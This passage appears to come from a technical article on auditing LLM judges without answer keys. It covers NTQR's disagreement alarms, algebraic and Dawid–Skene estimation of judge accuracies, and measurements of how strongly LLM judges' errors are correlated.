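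Apart from rounding, the ceiling is exact. Both judges can reach it if the key's labels are in the same proportions as the smaller counts, because we can always fill in the rest of each confusion matrix to match its totals. Rounding matters most on short tests. In the example, the best whole-number key has seven good answers and three bad ones, which makes the judges' lowest accuracies 2/7 and 1/3.

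For pass/fail verdicts, the ceiling is 1 minus the difference between the two pass rates. An alarm set at 50% therefore checks whether one judge passes at least 50 percentage points more answers than the other. With more than two judges, m(l) is the smallest of all the judges' counts.

The ten-item examples in NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* behave as the formula predicts:

| First judge's totals | Second judge's totals | Ceiling | Alarm set at 50% |
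|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 40% | fires |
| 2, 8 | 3, 7 | 90% | silent |
| 5, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 70% | silent |
| 5, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 90% | silent |

The ceiling applies to each judge's accuracy on its worst label, and overall accuracy can be much higher. If five of the ten answers are good, the judge that passed nine can be right about six of them and the judge that passed two can be right about seven. The evaluator also can't use this alarm to check a requirement for one label alone, such as a minimum sensitivity. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that, for any single label, some possible key allows every accuracy from 0% to 100%.

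### Recomputing the MT-Bench example

Corrada-Emmanuel's main demonstration uses the 25 MT-Bench comparisons from the first section. The panel of MT-Bench's authors answered "a" 5 times, "b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. An earlier Corrada-Emmanuel paper reports that these counts set off an alarm at 50%. The later paper reports that they set one off at anything above 46%.

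The published threshold doesn't follow from the counts. The smaller counts are 4, 10 and 3, so the ceiling is 17/25, or 68%. Suppose the key contains six a's, fifteen b's and four ties. The panel's confusion matrix could then be:

| Key | Panel: a | Panel: b | Panel: tie | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (6) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| b (15) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| tie (4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 10 | |

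And GPT-4's could be:

| Key | GPT-4: a | GPT-4: b | GPT-4: tie | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (6) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| b (15) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| tie (4) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 3 | |

Both tables have the right totals, and both graders are right about at least two-thirds of the items with each label. One acceptable key is enough to keep the alarm from firing, so an alarm set at 50% cannot fire here. No whole-number key does better than two-thirds, so the alarm fires only when it is set at two-thirds or higher. NTQR's documented rule gives the same result. At 50%, it requires twice a grader's number of right verdicts on each label to exceed the number of items with that label, and both graders pass.

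Two slips in the papers don't affect the result. The text of the earlier paper swaps the two graders, but the ceiling is the same if their counts are exchanged. The later paper's table of individual verdicts gives GPT-4 counts of 5, 18 and 2. With these counts, the smaller of the two graders' counts for each verdict are 5, 10 and 2, which still add up to 17, and a key with seven a's, fifteen b's and three ties would let both graders reach two-thirds.

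Matching the verdicts item by item doesn't support the claim either. In that table the graders disagree on 11 of the 25 comparisons. Applying the pair equations to the matched verdicts lowers the best achievable accuracy only from two-thirds to 62.5%. One answer key that allows this accuracy has six a's, sixteen b's and three ties. With that key, the panel could be right on 5 of the a's, 10 of the b's and all 3 ties, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 2.

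Corrada-Emmanuel's worked illustration is sound for the case it assumes, an answer key with eight a's, nine b's and eight ties. GPT-4 then can't be right on more than three of the eight ties. (The paper puts the limit at about 25%, which would fit the two ties in the table of verdicts.) But that is only one of 351 possible sets of counts, and the alarm needs a failure at all of them. It isn't clear where the 46% comes from. A programming error is possible, since NTQR's author calls the verification of the package "patchy" and invites reports of bugs.

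The graders did fail the requirement. Against the human experts' votes, the panel was right on one of the four a's, and the paper reports GPT-4's accuracy on ties as about 14%, or one in seven. But the totals can't prove the failure unless the evaluator also knows how many ties there were. The experts' key has seven, and a grader who answered "tie" three times can't be right on more than three of seven, or 43%, so an alarm set at 50% would then fire. NTQR lets the evaluator restrict the alarm to a range of keys for this purpose, but someone has to find out the range.

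### Three judges of arithmetic

The 2024 paper by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues gives an example where the alarm does fire. Three language models judged 281 answers that another model, Google's PaLM 2, gave to multistep arithmetic problems. Arithmetic has an answer key, so we can check whether the alarm was right. PaLM 2 got 44 answers right.

| Judge | Answers passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
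|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 135 | 77% | 57% | 60% |
| Mistral Large | 254 | 98% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47 | 48% | 89% | 83% |

If each judge has to be more than 50% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers, only Claude Haiku succeeds. Mistral Large failed because it marked nearly every answer as correct. GPT-4 Turbo narrowly failed because it marked only 21 of the 44 correct answers as correct, two short of the 23 it needed.

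The ceiling for Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo is (47 + 27)/281, or 26%, so the alarm goes off for that pair. The ceiling is 58% for Claude Haiku and Mistral Large and 69% for Claude Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, so the alarm does not go off for either, even though all three pairs contained a judge that had failed. An evaluator using only Claude Haiku and Mistral Large would have had no warning that one of them accepted 89% of wrong answers.

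When the alarm did fire, it didn't show that one judge was useless and the other was the most accurate of the three. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues accept this limit and compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which can't show what is burning or how to put it out.

They recommend larger groups of judges, so that some are likely to fail differently from the rest. This helps, but less than NTQR's documentation implies. According to it, an alarm with three judges will fire as long as one of them is behaving correctly. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are good, one judge is right about every answer and the other two are wrong about every answer. All three pass 50 answers. Because their totals are identical, the ceiling is 100% and the alarm doesn't fire at any setting below that.

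### How often would good judges set it off?

If two judges are each more than 90% accurate on good answers and on bad ones, their pass rates on the same set of answers must differ by less than 10 points, whichever model they grade and however their errors are related. A larger gap therefore proves that at least one judge falls short of that accuracy, provided each answer has a correct grade, even an unknown one, and both judges are answering the same question.

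The alarm can detect much less. Suppose one judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and the other passes everything. If they grade a model with a true accuracy of 80%, their expected pass rates are 74% and 100%. The 26-point gap puts the ceiling at 74%, so an alarm set at 50% doesn't fire. In expectation, it would fire only if the model were right half the time or less. A judge that tosses a coin is even harder to detect. It passes about 50% of answers, and the good judge passes between 10% and 90%, so the gap is at most about 40 points and the 50% alarm doesn't fire for any model, except by chance on a short test.

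Recent judges differ by less than 50 points even when they disagree badly. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared ways of judging whether a model admits to having used a hint. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and 10,276 times a model switched to the hinted answer. One system searched the model's written reasoning for set phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A "pass" here means that the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The last column gives the ceiling calculated from the two pass rates:

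| Type of hint | Panel system passed | Claude Sonnet 4 passed | Disagreed on | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.5% | 57% |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49.1% | 67% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29.3% | 90% |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 17.7% | 91% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 97% |

An alarm set at 50% does not go off in any row. On sycophancy hints, where the model sees someone else's suggested answer, agreement between the two systems had a kappa of only 0.06. Both could still be 56% accurate on each label if only about 5% of the cases were true failures to acknowledge the hint. The evaluator may find that share absurd, but the verdicts alone do not rule it out.

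The two systems disagreed on 19% of the grader-hint cases, but most of the disagreements cancelled out in the pass rates. From the pass rates alone, the average of the two accuracies could be as high as 97%. Comparing the verdicts item by item lowers that limit to 90.4%.

The alarm fires more often under a stricter requirement. At 80%, it fires for sycophancy and consistency hints. If we group the cases by model instead, the two systems' pass rates are more than 10 points apart for seven of the twelve models, so an alarm set at 90% fires for those seven. Both systems may still be doing their jobs well, because Young traces the disagreement to their definitions. The phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. If each system is right by its own definition, the alarm fired because no single answer key suits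 both, and the remedy would be to settle the definition rather than replace a judge.

On a more typical panel, even a strict alarm would have little chance of firing. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used three LLM judges to look for contradictions in two collections of privacy policies. The judges were unanimous on 83.6% of items in the first collection and 81.4% in the second. Any two of them therefore disagreed on at most 16.4% and 18.6% of items, and their pass rates can't have differed by more than that. So the ceiling for every pair is at least 83.6% on the first collection and 81.4% on the second, and an alarm set at 80% could not have fired.

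The alarm's silence is weak evidence that the judges are good, because only about 11% of the labels were positive. A judge that never reported a contradiction would have zero sensitivity, but its totals would differ by only 11 points from those of a judge that reported contradictions at that rate. The alarm would stay silent at any requirement below 89%. The totals are least informative about rare failures, which are often what an evaluator most wants a judge to catch.

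Comparing two judges' pass rates takes almost no work, so an evaluator who needs each judge to be 90% accurate on both labels may as well check whether the rates differ by more than 10 points. If they do, people have to label some items to find out which judge fell short. For pass/fail verdicts, the items on which the judges disagree are a good place to start, because exactly one judge is right on each.

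## Can judges' accuracies be estimated from their votes alone?

Counting the judges' verdicts rules out some possible accuracies but leaves a wide range. Getting a single estimate without human labels requires a further assumption, usually that the judges err independently on answers with the same true label. With pass/fail verdicts, three such judges are enough for a single estimate.

If their errors are independent, two judges can agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether an answer is good. The covariance of their votes measures this. It is the share of answers that both pass minus the product of their pass rates. It depends on each judge's J and on θ, the prevalence of good answers:

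covariance of judges 1 and 2 = θ(1 − θ) · J1 · J2

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply this formula to judges of AI agents. To see how it works, suppose that 80% of a large set of answers are good and three judges grade them:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 78% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% |
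| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 82% |

An evaluator who sees only the votes knows the pass rates and the three covariances, which are 0.048 for A and B, 0.0384 for A and C, and 0.032 for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the other judges:

0.048 × 0.0384 / 0.032 = 0.0576 = θ(1 − θ) · J_A²

The evaluator still can't separate θ from J_A, because weaker judges on an evenly split set could produce the same covariances as stronger judges on a lopsided one. This takes one more number, T, which involves all three judges at once. For each answer, subtract each judge's pass rate from its vote (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and multiply the three results. T is the average of these products, and under independence it equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) · J_A · J_B · J_C. Here it is −0.01152. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances removes every J:

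(1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)] = 2.25

This makes θ(1 − θ) equal to 0.16, so θ is 0.8 or 0.2. If θ is 0.8, then J_A is 0.6, and A's sensitivity is its pass rate plus (1 − θ) · J_A, which is 0.9.

*Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) explains why three is the right number of judges. With three judges, there are seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each judge. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so there are seven independent equations. Two judges give only three equations for five unknowns.

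### Two solutions

The other solution, θ = 0.2, swaps each judge's pass rates on good and bad answers. Only 20% of the answers are good, and A passes 30% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones. Its overall pass rate is still 78%, and all eight voting patterns are as common as before. More votes can't show which solution is true, so the evaluator needs outside information or another assumption.

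Ariel Jaffe and colleagues, who published a version of this method in 2015, assumed that more than half of the judges have a positive J. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), Corrada-Emmanuel instead picks the solution in which the judges' accuracies on the two labels have the larger total, which amounts to assuming that the J values have a positive sum. The two rules usually agree, but they give different solutions if one judge has a J of 0.9 and two have −0.1. Rough knowledge of the prevalence is also enough to choose between the solutions. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives the example of tax records, where we can expect high earners to be the minority.

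### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979 to estimate how often doctors err when they assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers. Each doctor has a confusion matrix, and the doctors' errors are independent given the patient's true label. The aim is to find the prevalences and confusion matrices that make the observed votes most probable. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the answer key and marking the judges against it:

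1. Give each answer a starting probability of being good, such as the share of judges that passed it.
2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional key. An answer that is 70% likely to be good counts as 0.7 of a good answer and 0.3 of a bad one. Calculate the prevalence and each judge's confusion matrix from this key.
3. Use the new error rates to recalculate each answer's probability of being good.
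4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, each judge's vote counts according to its estimated error rates. Suppose the algorithm has found the true rates for the three judges above, and A and B pass an answer that C fails. The chance of a good answer with these votes is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0576, and the chance of a bad one is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009. The probability that the answer is good is therefore 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.009), or about 86%.

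The method extends easily to more judges, more labels and missing votes. But it has the same two solutions, and the starting point usually determines which one it reaches. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the model to LLM judges' pass/fail verdicts and chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

It also can't make up for having too few judges. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the algorithm on labels from only two LLMs, but it took its starting prevalences and confusion matrices from 400 human labels. With two judges, many different sets of error rates fit the votes equally well, so the estimates probably depended heavily on the human labels.

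More labels also require more data. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 has a confusion matrix with 90 free entries, and a few hundred answers provide very little data on most of them. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scores to reduce the 90 entries to 10 numbers per judge, and proves that Dawid and Skene's model needs several times as many items for the same accuracy, even when both models are correct.

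### Condorcet's jurors and the algebraic solution

The older way to use several judges is to trust the majority, which the Marquis de Condorcet justified in 1785. If jurors err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% of the time with 101. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 35% of the time.

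An evaluator can grade judges by treating the majority's verdicts as the answer key. Even if the judges are good and independent, the grades will be inaccurate because the majority is sometimes wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel's algebraic solution never decides which answers are good. It writes the share of each voting pattern as a sum of two terms, one for good answers and one for bad. For "pass, fail, pass", with s for sensitivity and t for specificity:

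share = θ · s1(1 − s2)s3 + (1 − θ) · (1 − t1)t2(1 − t3)

The eight equations reduce to a quadratic for θ, and the judges' accuracies then follow from linear equations. This is the calculation from the start of the section, applied to the counts from one finished test instead of to probabilities. Condorcet's theorem and the algebraic solution both need independence. Condorcet's theorem also needs jurors who are better than 50% on each kind of question. The algebraic solution instead needs some way to choose between the quadratic's two roots, so it can handle judges that are mostly wrong about one label. However, it requires independence to hold exactly in the test's own counts.

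The algebraic estimate and the majority vote can differ greatly when one label is rare. Corrada-Emmanuel trained small neural networks on separate data and separate features, to make their errors nearly independent, and had three of them label 20,000 US census records by whether the person had a job. In this sample, 10% of the people had no job. The algebraic estimate of that share was 8.9%, while the majority vote gave 17.9%. The majority vote mislabelled 3,003 records. Using the algebraic estimates to decide each label reduced this to 1,720, although labelling everyone "employed" would have produced only 2,000 mistakes.

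### Three judges and 281 answers from PaLM 2

The best-documented test of the method on language models dates from about 2024, and all the models in it are long out of date. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* returns to the 281 arithmetic answers by Google's PaLM 2 from the previous section, with Gemini Pro in place of Claude Haiku. The judges had to say whether PaLM 2's written reasoning, its "trace", contained a mistake. By the answer key, 237 traces (84.3%) were wrong. These are the published votes:

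| Gemini Pro | Mistral Large | GPT-4 Turbo | Traces | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | fail | 189 | 20 |
| pass | pass | pass | 40 | 17 |
| pass | fail | fail | 24 | 0 |
| fail | pass | fail | 19 | 3 |
| fail | pass | pass | 6 | 3 |
| fail | fail | fail | 2 | 0 |
| pass | fail | pass | 1 | 1 |
| fail | fail | pass | 0 | 0 |

The algebraic method uses only the first four columns. Its two solutions put the share of wrong traces at 77.6% and 22.4%. NTQR chooses 77.6% because it is closer to the true share, but an evaluator without an answer key could not know that. Corrada-Emmanuel's rule of taking the solution with the larger total accuracy also gives 77.6%. Taking the solution that agrees better with the majority vote would have given 22.4%.

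NTQR also credits majority voting with an estimate of 84.0%, which looks almost perfect. But the majority failed only 45 of the 281 traces, so majority voting in the ordinary sense puts the share of wrong traces at 16.0%. The 84.0% is the mirror solution, in which the majority is wrong about every trace. The table compares the methods on the judges' accuracies:

| | Truth | Algebraic | Majority always right | Majority always wrong |
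|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traces that are wrong | 84.3% | 77.6% | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini Pro: wrong traces caught | 8.9% | 8.0% | 46.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini Pro: correct traces passed | 86.4% | 84.8% | 97.5% | 53.3% |
| Mistral Large: wrong traces caught | 11.0% | 13.4% | 57.8% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large: correct traces passed | 97.7% | 103.6% | 99.6% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo: wrong traces caught | 89.0% | 92.8% | 100% | 80.1% |
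| GPT-4 Turbo: correct traces passed | 47.7% | 49.6% | 19.9% | 0% |

The algebraic estimates of the judges' accuracies are off by 2.7 points on average, and the estimates from majority vote are off by 23. Majority vote makes Mistral Large appear to beat chance on both labels, although it missed 89% of the wrong traces. Reversing the majority gives the right prevalence, but it implies that GPT-4 Turbo never marked a correct trace as correct.

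This is an impressive result for a method with no answer key, but luck played a large part. The three covariances are only −0.002, −0.005 and 0.0125, and with 281 traces, unrelated votes would typically produce covariances of 0.005 to 0.007 by chance. The largest is between Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo. Applying the formula with the published key, about 0.004 of it came from both judges responding to the truth, and the other two thirds came from dependent errors. NTQR counts the trio as nearly independent because the largest covariance among errors was about 0.012, but that is nearly three times the covariance that came from responding to the truth.

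The algebraic estimate can change a lot when a single vote changes. Mistral Large failed one correct trace. If it had passed that trace, it would have been slightly more accurate, but the estimated share of wrong traces would have fallen from 77.6% to 62.2%.

### What an impossible estimate shows

A judge can't pass 103.6% of correct traces. NTQR treats such impossible results as an advantage of the algebraic method, because they show that the independence assumption has failed. Majority voting and expectation-maximisation can't reveal the failure this way, because their estimates always lie between 0% and 100%, however wrong they are. On these votes, the best fit from expectation-maximisation would have at least one rate at exactly 0% or 100%, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence of a very good or very bad judge.

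The algebraic method can also warn that the judges' errors are dependent. The share of wrong traces in a finite test is a ratio of two whole numbers, and the method's formula for it contains a square root. An irrational square root means the errors weren't exactly independent.

The proof is correct, but exact independence is too strict a condition to be useful. Mistral Large passed 43 of the 44 correct traces and GPT-4 Turbo passed 21. For their errors to be exactly independent, the number of correct traces that both judges passed would have to be 43 × 21/44 = 20.5. The actual number was 20. Because this number must be whole, no votes with these totals could have met the condition, even if the judges had no tendency to make the same mistakes.

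An evaluator learns very little from a warning that nearly always appears. Corrada-Emmanuel reports irrational estimates in every experiment in the 2024 paper, including those with networks designed to be nearly independent. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) had already conceded that the test has "limited practical use" because real samples always contain some correlation.

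The reverse inference fails too, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges: a rational estimate doesn't prove independence. In the example with one changed vote, every estimate is a fraction between 0% and 100%, so both warnings disappear just as the error in the prevalence grows from 7 points to 22. (The estimate does imply 106.1 correct traces, so a stricter check for whole numbers would still fire, but that check would reject almost every real test.)

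Estimates outside 0% to 100% are more informative, as are complex-valued estimates, which arise when the signs of the covariances are inconsistent. If judges are independent, and A tends to agree with B and B with C, then A and C should also tend to agree. On a large test, a clear violation of either condition is good evidence of dependent errors. On a small one, it may be due to chance, especially if a judge's true accuracy is close to 100%. Mistral Large's was 97.7%, so a modest error was enough to push its estimate above 100%. An impossible estimate is unreliable in either case, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator needs different judges or more answers.

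### When the judges share a wrong criterion

Some dependent errors produce no warning, however large the test is. Suppose three judges ignore correctness and look only at length. Each passes 90% of long answers and 20% of short ones, independently of the others, and long answers are no more likely to be correct. Every judge has a true J of 0, but their votes fit the model perfectly if length is substituted for correctness. The method therefore gives each judge a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a J of 0.7, and it reports the share of long answers as the share of correct ones. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would do the same.

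With a fourth judge, the evaluator can check the estimates by solving for each of the four possible trios and comparing the results. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjectured that if all four trios give the same estimates, the judges' errors must be independent. In three experiments with simple classifiers, chosen because they came closest to independence, consistent estimates tended to be accurate. But the conjecture is false, since four judges that respond only to length would agree perfectly and so make the same errors. Inconsistent estimates can show that no single two-valued property explains the votes, but consistent estimates can't show that the property behind the votes is correctness.

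*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check on language models that pick the best of many responses to a question. In 7 of 10 settings, Jaffe's unmodified method chose correct responses less often than a simple average of the judges' scores did. *FUSE* then adjusts the cut-offs that turn scores into votes until the votes look as independent as possible, and changes how the method combines them. The resulting system usually matched or beat methods that use some human labels. *CARE* (2026) instead adds shared influences such as length and style to the model as further hidden variables, though someone still has to decide which hidden variable is quality.

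In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, where the truth was known, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence between the judges increased. An estimate that used human labels for a random 10% of cases stayed within 1 point. They propose reporting a range that allows for a stated amount of dependence. In another simulated case, the truth was 52.5%, the model that assumes independence gave 50.2%, and the range was 41.3% to 59.7%. The amount of dependence to allow for can't be determined from the votes, so it has to come from human labels or other outside evidence. Without that evidence, they advise against using the estimates to rank agents.

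### Optimists and pessimists

A more recent test had better results. In *Recovering LLM-Persona Accuracies from Unlabeled Votes*, Friedman (2026) took six language models small enough to run locally and instructed each to act separately as an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic trader. Each persona labeled the same 64 market scenarios "bullish" or "bearish". Friedman had written the right answers in advance but used them only to check the estimates.

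For five of the six models, the algebraic method estimated the personas' accuracies with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. For example, it estimated 59% for a weak persona that was right on 57% of the bullish scenarios. With the sixth model, at least one persona gave the same answer to all 64 scenarios. A constant vote has zero covariance with the other personas' votes, so the equations have no unique solution. An evaluator can detect this problem without an answer key by checking whether every judge uses both labels. The overall rate of disagreement doesn't reliably show whether the method will work, since it was as low as 3% among the models that the method could evaluate.

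The estimates are surprisingly accurate, given that three personas of one model might be expected to share many errors. The personas' opposite leanings may explain this. An optimist errs mostly on bearish scenarios and a pessimist mostly on bullish ones, so there are few scenarios on which both can be wrong. Judges that all assess the same quality, without opposite leanings, may share more errors. Where the personas rarely disagreed and were mostly right, a majority vote would also have given good estimates.

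In Friedman's simulations of less favourable conditions, the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of scenarios, as in ordinary sampling. The built-in alarm detects judges whose errors tend to fall on different items, but it can miss judges that make the same mistakes, as we would expect models with similar training to do. When the judges are barely better than chance, the rule for choosing between the two solutions can pick the wrong one and reverse every grade. Friedman found majority voting safer in that case, though its estimates are biased.

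## How independent are the errors of LLM judges?

Majority votes and the estimates in the previous section both rely on judges making their mistakes independently. We can measure how far real judges depart from this by giving each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then correlating the two lists. If two judges have error rates e1 and e2, and both are wrong on a share e12 of the items, the correlation is

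φ = (e12 − e1·e2) / √[e1(1 − e1) · e2(1 − e2)]

Suppose two judges each get 30 of 100 items wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 items, which makes φ zero. If both are wrong on 17, φ is 0.08/0.21, or 0.38. If both are wrong on the same 30, φ is 1.

Survey statisticians have a similar problem, since four people from one household tell an interviewer less than four strangers do. Leslie Kish's formula, from a 1965 textbook, converts k correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

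effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here φ is the mean correlation over all pairs of judges. If each vote has variance σ², the average of k votes has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, the same as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 2.52, and no number of them could exceed 1/φ, which is 2.56.

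The effective number of votes measures how redundant the judges are, so three judges that toss coins have a φ of 0 and count as three full votes even though their votes carry no information. φ can also be positive when errors are independent in the sense used in earlier sections, which is independence among items with the same true label. For example, if two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, half the answers are bad, and errors are independent within each label, φ is 0.19 because both judges make most of their mistakes on bad answers.

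### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tasks involve language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Each of these three tasks had 1,000 items with labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the answer key. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two responses to a prompt.

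| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy of Dawid and Skene's algorithm | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

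For the language-inference predictions, Kohli estimated each judge's confusion matrix separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people, then simulated nine judges with those error rates voting independently. The real panels scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated ones across the four tasks. The best single judge beat the real panel on three tasks and roughly tied with it on MNLI. The best judge's score is slightly inflated because Kohli used the same answer key to choose the judge and to score it.

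All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The judges' errors are correlated even among items with the same true label, with a φ of 0.47 for "entailment", about 0.34 for "neutral" and 0.48 for "contradiction".

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness didn't help, leaving the panel worth 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456, which reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes, and lowered its accuracy to 69.2%.

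Other ways of combining the votes also helped little. Dawid and Skene's algorithm closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI. Weighting each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy, which requires the answer key, gained at most 0.2 points. Weights chosen to cancel the correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

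On MNLI, the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies, although choosing judges this way is the usual method of making a panel diverse. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

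### Newer judges, larger panels and open-ended work

Three of Kohli's four tasks involve no open-ended writing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used material closer to what LLM judges usually grade, such as learners' essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. One might expect Jev to make different mistakes from the LLMs because it works so differently.

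Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded material and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), the LLM judge gave the same wrong answer as Jev. They expected 50.3% if the errors were independent, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and true label. More reasoning effort raised the share to 97.2%, and more expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of the errors.

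Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also used rubrics that the researchers had rewritten, and most judges gave lower scores than people did. This could happen if the people followed conventions that the rubrics left out. In that case, the judges' shared errors come from the rubrics, which need fixing.

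Adding more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of language-inference task and found that they were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people when the aim was to estimate what share of people would choose each label, rather than to pick the majority's label. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would do as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people.

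Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found a similar number of effective votes, but their panel performed better. They gave seven models three prompts each and used the resulting 21 judges to check whether a product's description supports a claim about it, such as that its colour is silver. The mean φ was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models. Overall it was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority vote was 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

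However, the answer key is biased towards the panel. For 86% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without anyone checking it, because the panel's majority matched the label intended by the program that generated the example. Their audit implies that about 2% of all labels are wrong in a way that counts in the panel's favour. Correcting for this would put the panel at about 93% and the best judge between 90% and 94%, so the panel's lead is uncertain.

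In the same audit, a reviewer overturned none of 100 unanimous verdicts, which suggests an error rate below about 3%, compared with 9.1% in Kohli. Judging whether a description mentions a silver finish leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether one sentence implies another. The audited verdicts had also been checked against the intended label and matched it.

Language models' errors are also correlated outside judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came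 from different companies. This measure can't be applied to pass/fail judging, where two wrong judges always give the same verdict, but the trend suggests that more accurate judges won't necessarily be more independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. This figure may not apply to LLM judges, because forecasting is a different task from judging answers. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 50% make the same error whatever happens.

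### The same votes with two different answer keys

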